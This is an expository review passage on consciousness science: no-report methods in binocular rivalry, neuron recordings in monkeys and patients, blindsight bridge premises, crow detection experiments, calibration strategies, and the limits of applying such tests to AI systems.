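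Rival images often replace each other gradually, and patients may wait until the new picture is clear before they press, so the 1.5-second gap does not show that the brain had chosen an image before the patient saw it. The researchers also warn against using the timing as proof that this region starts the switch. In an earlier study, the activity of neurons in the human prefrontal cortex changed about one second before the report, but the difference between the studies could come from the patients or their instructions.

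Vanhoyland and colleagues used only one pair of pictures, a face and a place. Maier, Logothetis and Leopold found in monkeys that whether a neuron follows the percept can depend on the pictures used, so a neuron that did not follow it with this pair might have done so with another. The share of neurons able to follow the percept may therefore be higher than 64–69%.

Even so, these recordings are evidence against the worry that the monkeys' neurons followed the percept only because of months of training with levers and juice rewards. The patients had no such training, and most of the neurons tested in them also followed the percept.

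## Do these neurons follow what is seen or the act of reporting it?

Vanhoyland and colleagues' patients pressed a button when their percept changed. Logothetis's monkeys reported changes with levers, which they had spent months learning to use. To report rivalry, a monkey has to watch for a change, decide which image it sees, prepare a movement and expect juice at some point. It does all this at about the moment its percept changes, so a neuron involved in any of these steps could appear to follow the percept.

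This worry is greatest for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which takes part in deciding, remembering and planning. Early brain-imaging studies of people found strong activity there when one rival image replaced the other. Some theories hold that conscious sight depends on such activity. In the best known, global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes frontal cortex makes it available for reasoning, decisions and reports. Other theories hold that activity in the visual areas is enough, in which case the frontal activity in those studies might only reflect the button presses.

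### Inferring the percept from the eyes

A no-report method infers what someone sees from a sign such as their eye movements. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes repeatedly drift along with it and then jerk back, a movement called optokinetic nystagmus. If one eye is shown stripes moving left and the other is shown stripes moving right, the eyes drift in the direction the person reports seeing. Pupil size can also be used when one image is brighter, because the pupil responds to the brightness of the dominant image.

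Ned Block, in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it* (2019), describes a 2014 study in which Frässle and colleagues used nystagmus. They first checked these eye movements against people's reports, then scanned people who had no task. Frontal activity at each switch was much weaker than when people reported what they saw. It disappeared in one region, the middle frontal gyrus, according to Duman, Ehmann and colleagues in *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022). But Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (2014), note that two other frontal regions, both on the right, still responded.

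This procedure assumes that eye movements indicate what people see just as well after they stop reporting it. Researchers can at least ask people afterwards whether their percepts kept alternating, but they can't ask monkeys, so they have to validate the method in people or in other monkeys that have learned to report with levers.

Such reflexes also have weaknesses. Pupil size changes with arousal, surprise and attention. When the eyes track one moving picture, they hold it steady at the centre of gaze while the other picture slides across the retina, so the two eyes' inputs change along with the percept. Nystagmus continues in monkeys given low doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic that dulls awareness, so it does not prove that the animal consciously sees the movement.

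### A spot to follow in each picture

To avoid these problems, Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, put a separate small spot on each eye's picture. For example, they showed one eye a face and the other a taco. Both spots jumped at regular intervals to one of four positions, and they were never in the same position at once. Someone who sees only the face should see only the face's spot and therefore look at it.

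The researchers tested this on six people, who followed the spots and pressed buttons to report what they saw. The picture inferred from each person's gaze matched the reported one on 86% to 98% of trials, with an average of 93%.

Two monkeys then did the task without buttons or levers. They had already learned to look at a spot for juice, but nobody had trained them to report a percept. They learned the new task within a day or two. The spots jumped every 0.8 seconds, and the monkeys typically stayed with one picture's spot for 7.2 seconds, or nine jumps, before changing to the other. A monkey choosing spots at random after each jump would stay that long only once in 256 times.

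### Face neurons without levers

Hesse and Tsao recorded from two face patches, which are small regions of inferotemporal cortex where most neurons respond more to faces than to other things. One patch, AM, is further forward than the other, ML, and receives signals from it. The table covers neurons that responded differently to the face and the object when the picture on the screen really changed.

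| Face patch | Neurons tested | Followed the percept, with the same preference | Changed in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 348 | 200 (57%) | 34 (10%) |
| AM | 210 | 153 (73%) | 5 (2%) |

Most of these neurons therefore followed the percept even though the monkeys had no lever to pull. The monkeys wore red and cyan glasses to separate the two eyes' images, so a monkey following the face's spot always saw a spot of one colour with one eye. The neurons could have been responding to that colour or eye instead of the percept. The researchers swapped the colours and the eyes and retested 313 neurons. Most still preferred the same picture, so neither the colour nor the eye can explain the result.

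The researchers also trained a computer program to identify which picture a monkey was seeing on a single trial from the activity of many neurons at once. The program was right 95% of the time on average when the picture actually changed, and 78% of the time during rivalry.

### The suppressed picture in the same neurons

The lower score could mean that the eye movements sometimes did not match what the monkey saw, but the neurons' firing suggested another explanation. When an object was the only picture on the screen, face neurons fired less after each jump of the eyes. During rivalry, they fired more after each jump even while the monkey was following the object's spot, as if they were responding to the unseen face.

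Hesse and Tsao tested this with three pictures, A, B and C. In some blocks A competed with B, and in others A competed with C. They selected the trials on which the monkey was following A's spot, so it should have been seeing A in both cases. From the neurons' firing, a program could still identify whether the hidden picture was B or C 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was right 88% of the time when the monkey was following B's or C's spot.

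Errors in reading the monkey's percept are unlikely to account for this. If the monkey was really seeing B or C on a share *m* of the selected trials, and the program was always right on those trials and at chance on the rest, its accuracy would be *m* + (1 − *m*)/2. An accuracy of 74% would require *m* to be 48%, but in the six people, the percept inferred from the spots was wrong on only 2% to 14% of trials.

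The monkeys might also have seen blends of the two pictures. The researchers calculated that half-and-half blends would have to occur on 50–70% of trials to produce firing like that recorded during rivalry. All six people said that on most trials they saw no blend, but nobody can check this directly in the monkeys.

The same population of neurons carries information about both the seen and the hidden picture. Among 66 neurons from ML, those that fired more for B than for C when the monkey saw these pictures tended to do the same when they were hidden (a correlation of 0.55). Hesse and Tsao conclude that no subset of these neurons reflects only what the monkey sees. The information about the percept is in the pattern of activity across the population.

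They also conclude that the competition is not fully settled by the time signals reach these patches. Duman and colleagues add that a later area, perhaps in the frontal lobe, might therefore help settle it.

### Is following a spot a kind of report?

The monkeys earned juice for looking at a spot, under a different rule from the one for pulling a lever. A monkey got juice if it kept its gaze within half a degree of *either* spot for at least half of the trial. It did not have to decide whether it was seeing a face, and it gained nothing by following one picture's spot rather than the other's.

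The spots' positions in Hesse and Tsao's task also changed unpredictably, so the monkey might look up for the face on one trial and down for it on the next. A monkey trained with levers always makes the same movement for the same kind of picture, so a neuron that fires before that movement will seem to follow the percept.

However, the monkey still chose between two spots and acted on its choice. It also had to attend to the spot it followed, and perhaps to the picture around it. Attention to the face could make face neurons fire more even if the monkey saw both pictures throughout. Such a monkey could follow one spot for several seconds by keeping to its colour, and still get all its juice. The people's reports make this unlikely, but the monkeys' eye movements alone cannot rule it out. So the monkey no longer has to classify the picture and make a fixed response to it, but the method does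 not separate seeing a picture from attending to it.

### Recordings from prefrontal cortex

Researchers have used two other no-report methods to study the prefrontal cortex. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues used flash suppression in *Neuronal Discharges and Gamma Oscillations Explicitly Reflect Visual Consciousness in the Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2012). According to *Desynchronization and rebound of beta oscillations* (2013), a follow-up on the same recording sites, two monkeys earned juice just for keeping their gaze on a spot while a new picture shown to one eye hid an older one shown to the other.

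Neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex fired more when their preferred picture became visible and less when a new picture hid it. Their firing still weakly reflected the hidden picture. But a slower rhythm in the local field potential at these sites, between 15 and 30 cycles a second, weakened whenever the percept changed and recovered about 400 milliseconds later, whichever picture the monkey was seeing.

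The two monkeys the researchers recorded from never reported what they saw. To check that the new picture hid the old one, the researchers had another monkey view the same pictures and use levers to report what it saw. Its reports are good evidence that the method works in macaques, but not that it worked on every trial in the two recorded monkeys.

Flash suppression also changes the screen at the moment the percept changes. Hesse and Tsao object that the neurons may be responding to the change on the screen. Adding a second picture can weaken a neuron's response to the first even when both stay visible. Safavi and colleagues, who include members of the team behind the 2012 experiment, accept that it cannot show what prefrontal neurons do when the percept changes while the screen stays the same. They also accept that these neurons might only be receiving the result from the temporal lobe,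 or monitoring it.

Vishal Kapoor and colleagues therefore turned to ordinary rivalry, in a study published as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. They placed grids of electrodes in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, showed the two eyes gratings moving in opposite directions, and used the monkeys' nystagmus to infer which grating they perceived. Duman and colleagues quote the study's finding that prefrontal firing was "robustly modulated in accordance with the animal's conscious perception".

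Members of the same team reported a related experiment in *Bistability of prefrontal states gates access to consciousness* (Dwarakanath, Kapoor and colleagues, 2020). Jensen and Ferrante (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex oscillations update and stabilize consciousness during binocular rivalry*, explain that the experiment used a 10-by-10 grid of electrodes in each of two macaques. The researchers could tell from the neurons' firing which direction a monkey was seeing.

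This method has its own problem, because a monkey's eyes drift up when it sees upward movement and down when it sees downward movement. A neuron that seems to follow the percept might instead be responding to the eye movements. However, prefrontal neurons also followed the percept in the 2012 experiment, in which the monkeys had to keep their gaze within one degree of the spot. Eye movements are therefore unlikely to explain all percept-following activity in this region, although that experiment used flash suppression rather than rivalry.

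Dwarakanath and colleagues also found bursts of slow activity, at 1–9 cycles a second, before spontaneous switches. Neurons that preferred one direction changed their firing only afterwards. When the gratings on the screen really changed, the slow activity came mainly after the change, according to a 2018 conference abstract by Dwarakanath, Kapoor and colleagues. Jensen and Ferrante take the bursts as evidence that changes in the percept begin in prefrontal cortex. They recognise that recordings alone can't establish this, and propose cooling or drugging the region to see whether rivalry changes. The eyes may also lag behind a new percept, in which case activity during the switch would seem to come before it.

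### The bored monkey

Block accepts that researchers can read a monkey's percept from its prefrontal cortex without asking for a report, but he denies that this makes prefrontal activity part of conscious sight. He raises what he calls the "bored monkey" problem: the monkeys spend hours watching gratings move up and down with little else to do, and they may well think about what they are watching. If a monkey thinks "up" when it sees upward movement and "down" when it sees downward movement, electrodes in its prefrontal cortex may be recording the thought. Daydreams about something else would not matter, because they would not change when the percept does.

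One answer is that the monkeys in the flash-suppression work had never learned to tell the pictures apart for a reward, so they had no trained decision to make silently. But, as Block replies, an animal can think about a picture without such training. Hesse and Tsao answer instead that their monkeys were too busy to be bored, because following a spot that jumps every 0.8 seconds is demanding and has nothing to do with faces. This weakens the objection, but the six people followed the spots and kept track of the pictures at the same time, although their spots jumped only every two seconds.

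Duman and colleagues worry that removing the report can hide activity that belongs to conscious sight, whereas Block's objection is that it can leave in other activity. People with no task soon lose interest, and their minds wander. Frontal activity might then fall because they are paying less attention to the images, so the drop that Frässle and colleagues found need not mean that frontal areas are involved only in reporting.

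Block's own solution is to make the switches so inconspicuous that nobody thinks about them. He cites a human experiment by Brascamp and colleagues, in which each eye saw a field of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the two fields had different colours, people easily noticed one replacing the other. When the colours were the same, they could not tell these rivalry switches from the regular changes in direction. The scanner detected extra frontal activity at the conspicuous switches but not at the inconspicuous ones. Block concludes that frontal areas may be involved in noticing a change rather than in experiencing it.

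Phillips and Morales object in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms* (2020) that people could have been thinking about the dots all along. The experiment compared periods with a rivalry switch to periods without one, and both were full of changes that looked the same. The comparison would cancel out any thoughts about those changes, but also any frontal activity needed to experience them. Researchers can match people's thoughts only by making the two conditions look alike, and then every theory predicts that frontal activity will match too.

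Block replies in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* that the two fields did look different, since their dots moved in different directions, even if people did not notice. He argues that if prefrontal cortex held the content of the percept, its activity would strengthen and weaken as each field became dominant and was then suppressed, which does not happen when dots simply change direction. But he had already conceded that a scanner might miss differences as fine as the directions of dots. The experiment therefore leaves the role of prefrontal cortex open. The monkey recordings are more sensitive, but they do not use inconspicuous switches.

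### Rereading the lever-press results

The no-report results most strongly support the temporal lobe findings. Neurons there follow the percept even in monkeys that have never reported one, so lever presses cannot be the main cause of this activity. The drop from about 90% of neurons with levers to 57–73% without them does not measure how much the levers contributed, because the two studies used different recording sites, pictures and analyses, and the percept inferred from the spots is sometimes wrong.

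These neurons no longer seem to respond only to the picture the monkey sees. Hesse and Tsao point out that in the lever experiment, too, the neurons' firing changed less during rivalry than when the picture really changed. Researchers could attribute this to monkeys pulling the wrong lever. But the hidden picture has now been detected in the firing of the same kind of neurons, so Logothetis's suggestion that the competition is over by this stage looks too simple.

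In the thalamus, slow rhythms followed the percept only when monkeys were reporting it. This suggested that the rhythms came from reporting, but Duman and colleagues note that the displays also differed. The displays the monkeys reported on hid the target about half of the time, while each display they only watched either always hid it or never did. The rhythms might therefore depend on how ambiguous the display was.

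Bahmani and colleagues found some of the effect in V1 of anaesthetised monkeys, so that part needs neither a report nor thought. The counts of V4 and MT neurons that follow the percept come from monkeys that reported it with levers, so we do not know how many would follow it without a report.

Researchers do not seem to have published new recordings from monkeys' neurons during rivalry since 2023. Vanhoyland and colleagues' recordings from patients are more recent, but they relied on button presses. Patients with electrodes could also do the moving-spot task, first with buttons and then without. Comparing the two would show how much reporting adds to the firing of the same neurons, and the patients could say afterwards what they saw and whether they were thinking about it.

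## What must be true for a human contrast to carry over to a monkey?

A monkey cannot tell researchers what it saw, so any conclusion about its experience has to start from what people report. In both the blindsight and rivalry experiments, researchers find two conditions that people describe differently, then put a monkey in similar conditions and train it to respond. If its responses differ in the way people's reports do, the researchers conclude that its experience differs too.

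That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. In people, the two conditions differ in experience, and not only in how willing people are to report it or how well they process the stimulus.
2. The monkey's trained response can stand in for a person's report.
3. The brain systems behind the human effect correspond to systems in the monkey.
4. When people and monkeys show the same effect, it has the same cause in both.
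5. The monkey is conscious of something to begin with.

The first premise is about people alone. The other four are bridge assumptions, which researchers need in order to apply a sign of consciousness found in one kind of subject to another kind.

### What supports the premises, and what would undermine them

The human contrast must be a real difference in awareness, which researchers can test in humans alone. For rivalry, the main evidence is that viewers say one of the images has vanished. For blindsight, it is that the patient G.Y. reported awareness far less often in his affected field than in his normal field, even when he was equally accurate in both. The difference in awareness would not be real if better questioning showed that people had been aware of what they denied seeing, as Phillips believes is the case in blindsight.

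A recent experiment with healthy people shows that this is a real possibility. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers lines that were slightly out of alignment. The lines either appeared for only one to three milliseconds or were followed immediately by another pattern meant to hide them. The researchers measured visibility with a task that a strict criterion for reporting "seen" could not bias. They found some signs of perception without awareness, but no conclusive evidence. We can infer little from this about patients with V1 damage, but it is a reason for caution when an experiment relies on healthy people's reports that they did not see a brief flash.

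The evidence that a trained response can stand in for a report is stronger for rivalry than for blindsight. In the rivalry task, the monkeys pressed the levers correctly on checks with known answers, and their presses changed with contrast as people's reports do. In the blindsight task, touching a square may have meant several things. Evidence against the premise would be people learning one of these tasks through rewards alone, without instructions, and then describing an experience that did not match their responses.

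Good evidence suggests that the brain systems correspond. In both species, visual processing divides beyond V1 into a ventral stream, which runs to the temporal lobe and serves recognition, and a dorsal stream, which runs to the parietal lobe and guides movement. Allen-Hermanson draws on a theory by the psychologists Milner and Goodale in which losing V1 disables the ventral stream. The dorsal stream keeps working because it still receives signals through the colliculus and the pulvinar. This would explain why patients and lesioned monkeys can both locate things they cannot recognise. Vanhoyland and colleagues also see parallels between the neurons they recorded in people and those in the macaque's inferotemporal cortex.

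Kelly and Mole object that the human brain is much larger relative to the body than the monkey's, and that this difference might matter for consciousness. Allen-Hermanson replies that Kelly and Mole's own explanation of the monkeys' behaviour relies on human studies of memory and attention, so they also assume that the two species are alike. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true.

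A better reason for doubt is that different pathways can produce similar behaviour. Allen-Hermanson notes that cats without V1 behave much like animals with blindsight, although their remaining vision apparently relies on a different pathway from the one in primates. The comparison between monkeys and humans would be weaker if monkeys located targets through a route that plays no part in human blindsight. Koch (2026) points out in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* that even in people, it is often unclear whether a brain signal reflects conscious processing itself, a prerequisite for it, or a consequence of it.

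The premise that like effects have like causes is most convincing when the shared effect is unusual. Many mechanisms could make an animal switch between two responses, but fewer would make it stay longer with one image because the other had become fainter. A system that produced the same effects in the same detail through a quite different mechanism would cast doubt on the premise. Fruit flies already show rivalry-like timing, so timing alone is weak evidence of a shared cause.

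Researchers disagree about this premise. In *Animal consciousness* (2021), Robert Hampton, a psychologist who studies memory in monkeys, calls those who infer consciousness from shared behaviour "inclusivists" and those who want further evidence "agnostics". An agnostic might ask why a cockroach must feel fear to run from a shoe, when a signal from its senses to its legs would be enough. The same disagreement arises over memory. Damage to the temporal lobes removes kinds of memory that people experience consciously, and monkeys with such damage lose similar abilities. Agnostics accept these findings but still want evidence that the monkeys had been conscious of the memories they lost.

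Hampton thinks more parallels will not settle the matter. Researchers need a theory of what consciousness does, so that they can identify behaviour that would be impossible without it. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, no behavioural experiment could detect it in an animal.

### The premise that the experiments assume

Neither line of work tests whether the monkey is conscious of anything. A monkey with no experience could in principle touch the light or the square, or pull the levers during rivalry, just as a conscious monkey would. Since both possibilities predict the same behaviour, the results cannot make either more likely.

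The philosopher John Searle made a related point about people in 2000. He suggested that the difference between normal sight and blindsight may not be the key to explaining consciousness, though it seems so at first because only normal sight is conscious. A patient with blindsight is awake and conscious of many other things, so the comparison may show what adds *visual* experience to a person who is already conscious, without showing what makes anyone conscious in the first place.

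Allen-Hermanson answers that being a conscious creature may be nothing more than having conscious sight, hearing, pain, planning and so on. If so, researchers could explain consciousness one function at a time. He points out that several other senses have versions of blindsight. Some patients can locate a touch they do not feel, and others respond to sounds they do not consciously hear. But he thinks it is too early to rule out a common factor that makes all these functions conscious.

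That plan is promising for people, because they can report which side of each comparison they experience, but it does not help in the same way with monkeys. If each function can work without consciousness, perhaps all of them can do so in the same animal. Allen-Hermanson takes this possibility seriously and calls such animals "natural zombies".

He suggests identifying these animals by asking whether their perception resembles normal human sight or blindsight. Toads, for example, try to catch small objects that move horizontally and freeze at larger ones, and frogs treat a moving black rectangle as prey. This resembles blindsight, in which people can locate a moving target but have trouble recognising it. A macaque's perception in its normal visual field is much more like ordinary human sight, since the animal recognises objects there and can sort trials with a light from trials without one.

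This comparison gives a reason to think monkeys see consciously, but it is not an independent test. It works only if the features that separate sight from blindsight in people also separate conscious from unconscious vision in other animals. The argument for the last premise therefore depends on the other bridge assumptions.

### Calibrating a measure without a perfect standard

Scientists have often had to develop a measure before they had a reliable one to check it against. In *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (2023), Michel compares consciousness research to the early study of temperature. Before thermometers, people judged temperature by touch, though they knew it could mislead them. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in warm water, even though its temperature is the same.

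Early instruments called thermoscopes matched touch in ordinary cases, which gave scientists some reason to trust them. They also gave a single reading in cases where touch gave conflicting results. Scientists could therefore conclude that thermoscopes were better than touch, even though they had started with touch.

Michel thinks researchers can do the same for consciousness, beginning with two rough principles. The first is that the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. The second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The first principle makes performance on a visual task a reasonable guide to consciousness in most cases. But in blindsight, performance conflicts with the second principle, because patients perform well but say they see nothing. A method that agrees with performance in ordinary cases and with patients'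 reports in blindsight would therefore be a better guide than performance alone.

Michel calls this comparison of methods concordance-calibration. In his other approach, model-calibration, researchers work out what the results would look like if a particular error were affecting them. For example, Fleming and Dolan modelled one person who placed the best possible bets and another who disliked losing money. Real people's bets resembled the second person's, so the researchers could estimate how much this dislike had distorted the measure.

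Yoshida and Isa tested whether a strict response criterion alone could explain their monkeys' responses. Hesse and Tsao instead checked whether their no-report method agreed with people's button presses before using it with monkeys.

The monkey work also falls short of Michel's standard in sample size. He expects some biases to average out across a group, because one person may be too cautious and another too bold. Most of these monkey experiments used two or three animals, which is too few to rely on such averaging.

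There is also no equivalent for monkeys of the principle that people can usually tell what they are conscious of. When G.Y.'s performance conflicts with his report, Michel can use that principle to justify trusting the report. When a monkey locates a light in one task but responds "blank" to it in another, researchers trust the "blank" response because that is how they interpret people. They have calibrated the monkey's responses against what the screen showed and how humans behave, but not against any agreed example of a monkey having, or lacking, an experience.

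### Moving from people to their neighbours

*Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that Michel's account does not fully answer the sceptics, and recommends treating consciousness as a natural kind. A natural kind is a group of things that share an underlying nature, rather than things people happen to group together. Heat is the usual example in this debate.

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called the iterative natural kind strategy. Researchers begin by trying several tests on healthy adults, whom everyone accepts as conscious and who can report their experience, and put more trust in the tests that agree. They then apply these tests to a nearby group, such as infants, unresponsive patients or close animal relatives, and may add new tests that suit that group. If the tests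 agree again, researchers trust them more. If the tests conflict, researchers revise how much they trust them, even in healthy adults. They move on to less familiar cases only after this step.

When tests conflict, Bayne and colleagues recommend asking how often each one is likely to be wrong. Suppose that conscious animals pass test A 80% of the time and unconscious ones pass it 10% of the time. Conscious animals fail test B 40% of the time and unconscious ones fail it 90% of the time. A monkey passes A and fails B. If we began by thinking it equally likely to be conscious or not, and the two tests make their errors independently, the odds that it is conscious are now

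(0.8 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 3.6 to 1

The probability that the monkey is conscious is about 78% if unconscious monkeys pass test A 10% of the time, but only about 47% if they pass it 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why the bridge assumptions matter. Researchers can estimate a test's error rates in people, but Bayne and colleagues stress that the rates may be different in another population.

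The procedure also needs a way to decide which groups are close to healthy adults. Bayne and colleagues leave this open, because the answer could depend on behaviour, brain structure or ancestry. Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), argue that researchers should include many kinds of animals from the start. Researchers can choose from a wide range of animal tests, including tests of learning, decision-making and sleep, and can combine many of them with methods that may separate conscious from unconscious processing. Brown and colleagues cite Cowey and Stoerig's experiment as an example of this combination.

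Bayne, Seth and colleagues replied in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024) that they had already counted close animal relatives as neighbours. They still think evidence from healthy adults should come first. For instance, researchers linked rapid eye movements in sleep with dreaming only because people woke up and described their dreams.

In *Seeing Beyond the Human*, Kingir and Wilke recommend establishing methods that reflect people's experience before transferring them to animals. Work on rivalry in monkeys largely followed this order, but work on blindsight followed it less closely. Researchers knew that monkeys without V1 kept some vision before they discovered blindsight in people, and Cowey and Stoerig tested monkeys on the light-or-blank task seven years before they published a comparison with four blind men.

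Researchers have also reconsidered some signs of conscious vision after testing them in animals. Eye movements that follow a moving pattern became less convincing as a sign of awareness when they persisted in monkeys given ketamine. But the procedure also requires checking whether different tests agree in the same population, ideally in the same animals. The blindsight and rivalry experiments used different monkeys, so we do not know whether an animal that gave clear results in one would do so in the other.

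Even perfect agreement between human and monkey results would be hard to interpret if consciousness is not a natural kind. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* warns that assumptions that work within the human population do not automatically extend to animals. Researchers first have to find out whether the same cluster of properties exists in both humans and monkeys.

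### Monkeys that never had to report

In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) tried to do without one of the bridge assumptions by avoiding the need for a trained report. They looked for a task in which people do opposite things depending on whether they consciously see a cue, then gave it to monkeys with intact brains.

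The summary *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* describes how 36 people searched for a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. In another condition, the star lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before a second image masked it. People said they were unaware of these stars, but they did significantly worse than chance because the stars drew them to the wrong chest.

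The monkeys did the same. They learned to use the visible cues, but with the brief ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. If a brief cue drew a monkey to the wrong side on a share *c* of trials and the monkey guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be (1 − *c*)/2. For an accuracy of 43.5%, *c* is 13%. The effect was therefore small, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

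*Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024) reports a similar pattern in monkeys' eye movements. The monkeys looked at a target sooner when a long cue had appeared on the opposite side than when there had been no cue. After a very brief cue they were slower, because their attention had gone to the cue first.

Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys have both conscious and unconscious vision. The researchers see the opposite effects of short and long cues as a double dissociation, which psychologists often treat as strong evidence for two separate systems. Hampton disagrees, because a double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two kinds of behaviour. Ben-Haim and colleagues changed only how long the cue lasted and measured the effect on one task.

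A single system could also produce the results. Suppose every cue attracts attention, and a monkey can learn to resist it only if the signal is strong enough. Brief cues would draw the monkey to the wrong side and long ones would help it choose the correct side, without any switch from unconscious to conscious vision. Hampton also asks why consciousness should be necessary for looking away from a star when people can learn grammatical rules and complex movements without it.

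So the experiment avoids the question of what a lever or a square means to the monkey, but it relies more on the assumption that like effects have like causes. The researchers are more careful in places than their paper's title suggests. Their summary says the monkeys may have "a similarly characterized processing mode" instead of conscious awareness, and two of them told the Yale Daily News for *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys* that it is hard to "prove" conscious experience in animals without language.

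### Crows that reported a faint square

Researchers can relax the premise about matching brain systems by studying crows. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and birds do not have a layered cerebral cortex like ours. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) recorded from neurons in crows trained to report whether they had seen a grey square.

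In the task described in *The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021), a square appeared on half of the trials, and on some of those it was so faint that the two crows detected it only about half of the time. After a 2.5-second delay, a red or blue cue indicated how the bird should answer.

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| Square appeared | Respond | Do not respond |
| No square | Do not respond | Respond |

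Until the coloured cue appeared, the crow could not know whether it would have to move, so neurons that predicted its answer during the delay could not have been preparing the movement. The crow had to move as often to report "no square" as to report "square". This is another advantage over Yoshida and Isa's yes-no task, in which the monkeys always moved their eyes to say yes and kept them still to say no.

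The researchers recorded 488 neurons in an area that does a similar job to our prefrontal cortex, and 262 of them were involved in the task. Some fired as soon as the square appeared, and fired more for brighter squares. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity predicted what the crow would report, even when it mistakenly reported a square on a blank trial.

Nieder and colleagues interpret this later activity as a marker of conscious perception. If they are right, such a marker does not require a cerebral cortex. Güntürkün adds that parts of the bird brain have circuits that resemble those of the cortex, and that the bird brain's areas connect through a few major hubs, much as in mammals. Researchers would then still need a premise about brain systems, but they would have to assume that the two brains match in organisation instead of anatomy.

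To answer, the crows also had to remember whether they had seen the square. A neuron whose activity during the delay predicted the answer might therefore have been storing the decision "square" or "no square". The coloured cue rules out the possibility that this activity reflected a planned movement, but it cannot show whether the activity reflected an experience or a decision about what was there.

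### Does rivalry change more than experience?

In *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (Neuron, May 2026), Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux raise a further objection that applies to the crows and to many experiments on people. According to AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, they argue that rivalry, masking and the detection of faint stimuli often change how well the brain processes a stimulus as well as whether the person experiences it. Most claims about consciousness in animals and other unusual cases rest on markers of "the general capacity for information processing", according to the paper's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*. The researchers think blindsight is a better guide, because patients can lose the experience of seeing while keeping much of their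 visual processing.

The crow experiment shows how this can happen even when the stimulus stays the same. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, an animal that detects half of the faint squares has set its criterion at the mean strength of the evidence from those squares. The evidence averages about 0.8 standard deviations above that mean for the squares it reports and about 0.8 below for the squares it misses. The crow's brain therefore had a much stronger signal on the trials when it reported a square, whether or not it experienced anything.

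The objection also applies to rivalry. People become less sensitive to test spots shown to the suppressed eye, so suppression reduces what they can do with a stimulus. When a neuron in a monkey's temporal lobe fires less for a suppressed face, it may therefore reflect weaker processing rather than a lost experience. The share of neurons that follow the percept rises from V1 to the temporal lobe, but we would expect that in either case.

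The brain continues to process a suppressed image, as the tilt aftereffect and Hesse and Tsao's recordings show. Visible and suppressed images therefore differ partly in experience and partly in processing, and we cannot tell from rivalry alone how much of the difference lies in each.

The table compares how well the main experiments separate performance from experience. "Performance" means how well the subject can use the stimulus, not counting the response that researchers treat as evidence of experience.

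| Comparison | Same stimulus? | Equal performance? | Evidence of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: dominant and suppressed images | Yes | No | Verbal or button report |
| Monkeys: dominant and suppressed images | Yes | Probably not | Trained report |
| G.Y.: normal and affected fields | No | Yes | Separate report of awareness |
| Lesioned monkeys: faint dots in the normal field and bright dots in the affected field | No | At least as good in the affected field | Yes-no response |
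| Intact monkeys: visible and brief cues | No | No | Comparison with people |
| Crows: detected and missed squares | Yes | No | Delayed yes-no response |

Yoshida and Isa's experiment is the strongest of the animal studies. One of their monkeys located dots about equally well in both visual fields, but in the yes-no task it missed many more dots in the affected field. Poor visual processing in general cannot explain this difference between the tasks.

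Some philosophers doubt that researchers should try to equalise performance. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* makes this case using the earlier comparison between height and bone length. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, although their bones are the same length. It would still be a mistake to study the advantages of being tall by comparing the same people in the morning and at night, because this would remove nearly all of the difference in height. If global workspace theory is right, being able to use information is part of being conscious of it, so an experiment that equalises performance removes part of consciousness itself. Researchers would have to assume that the theory is false before they could treat performance as a separate factor.

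If Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues are right, though, the rivalry and blindsight experiments in monkeys have different weaknesses. In rivalry, the monkeys' reports closely match people's, but the human contrast mixes differences in experience with differences in processing, and the monkey version has the same problem. Blindsight gives a cleaner contrast in people, but the lesioned monkeys gave no separate report of awareness. Their yes-no response measures how well they detect dots, so treating it as a report of experience mixes experience with processing again, which the blindsight contrast was supposed to avoid.

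## Which of these assumptions would a test of AI take over?

Researchers could test an artificial system for something like blindsight, in which the system classifies images correctly while reporting that it detected nothing. To treat the result as evidence about experience, they would need the same five premises as in the monkey experiments, but most of the support for them would be different.

| Premise | Support in monkeys | For an artificial system |
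|---|---|---|
| The human contrast is a real difference in experience | Human reports | The same reports, with the same doubts |
| The response can stand in for a report | Training through reward, with checks against known answers | The system may have learned to describe experience from human text, and later training shapes its answers |
| The underlying systems correspond | Shared ancestry and similar anatomy | At most, a similar way of organising information |
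| Like effects have like causes | Unusual effects in common, in closely related brains | The system may be imitating people |
| The subject is conscious of something | Most researchers accept this, though the experiments do not test it | Researchers disagree |

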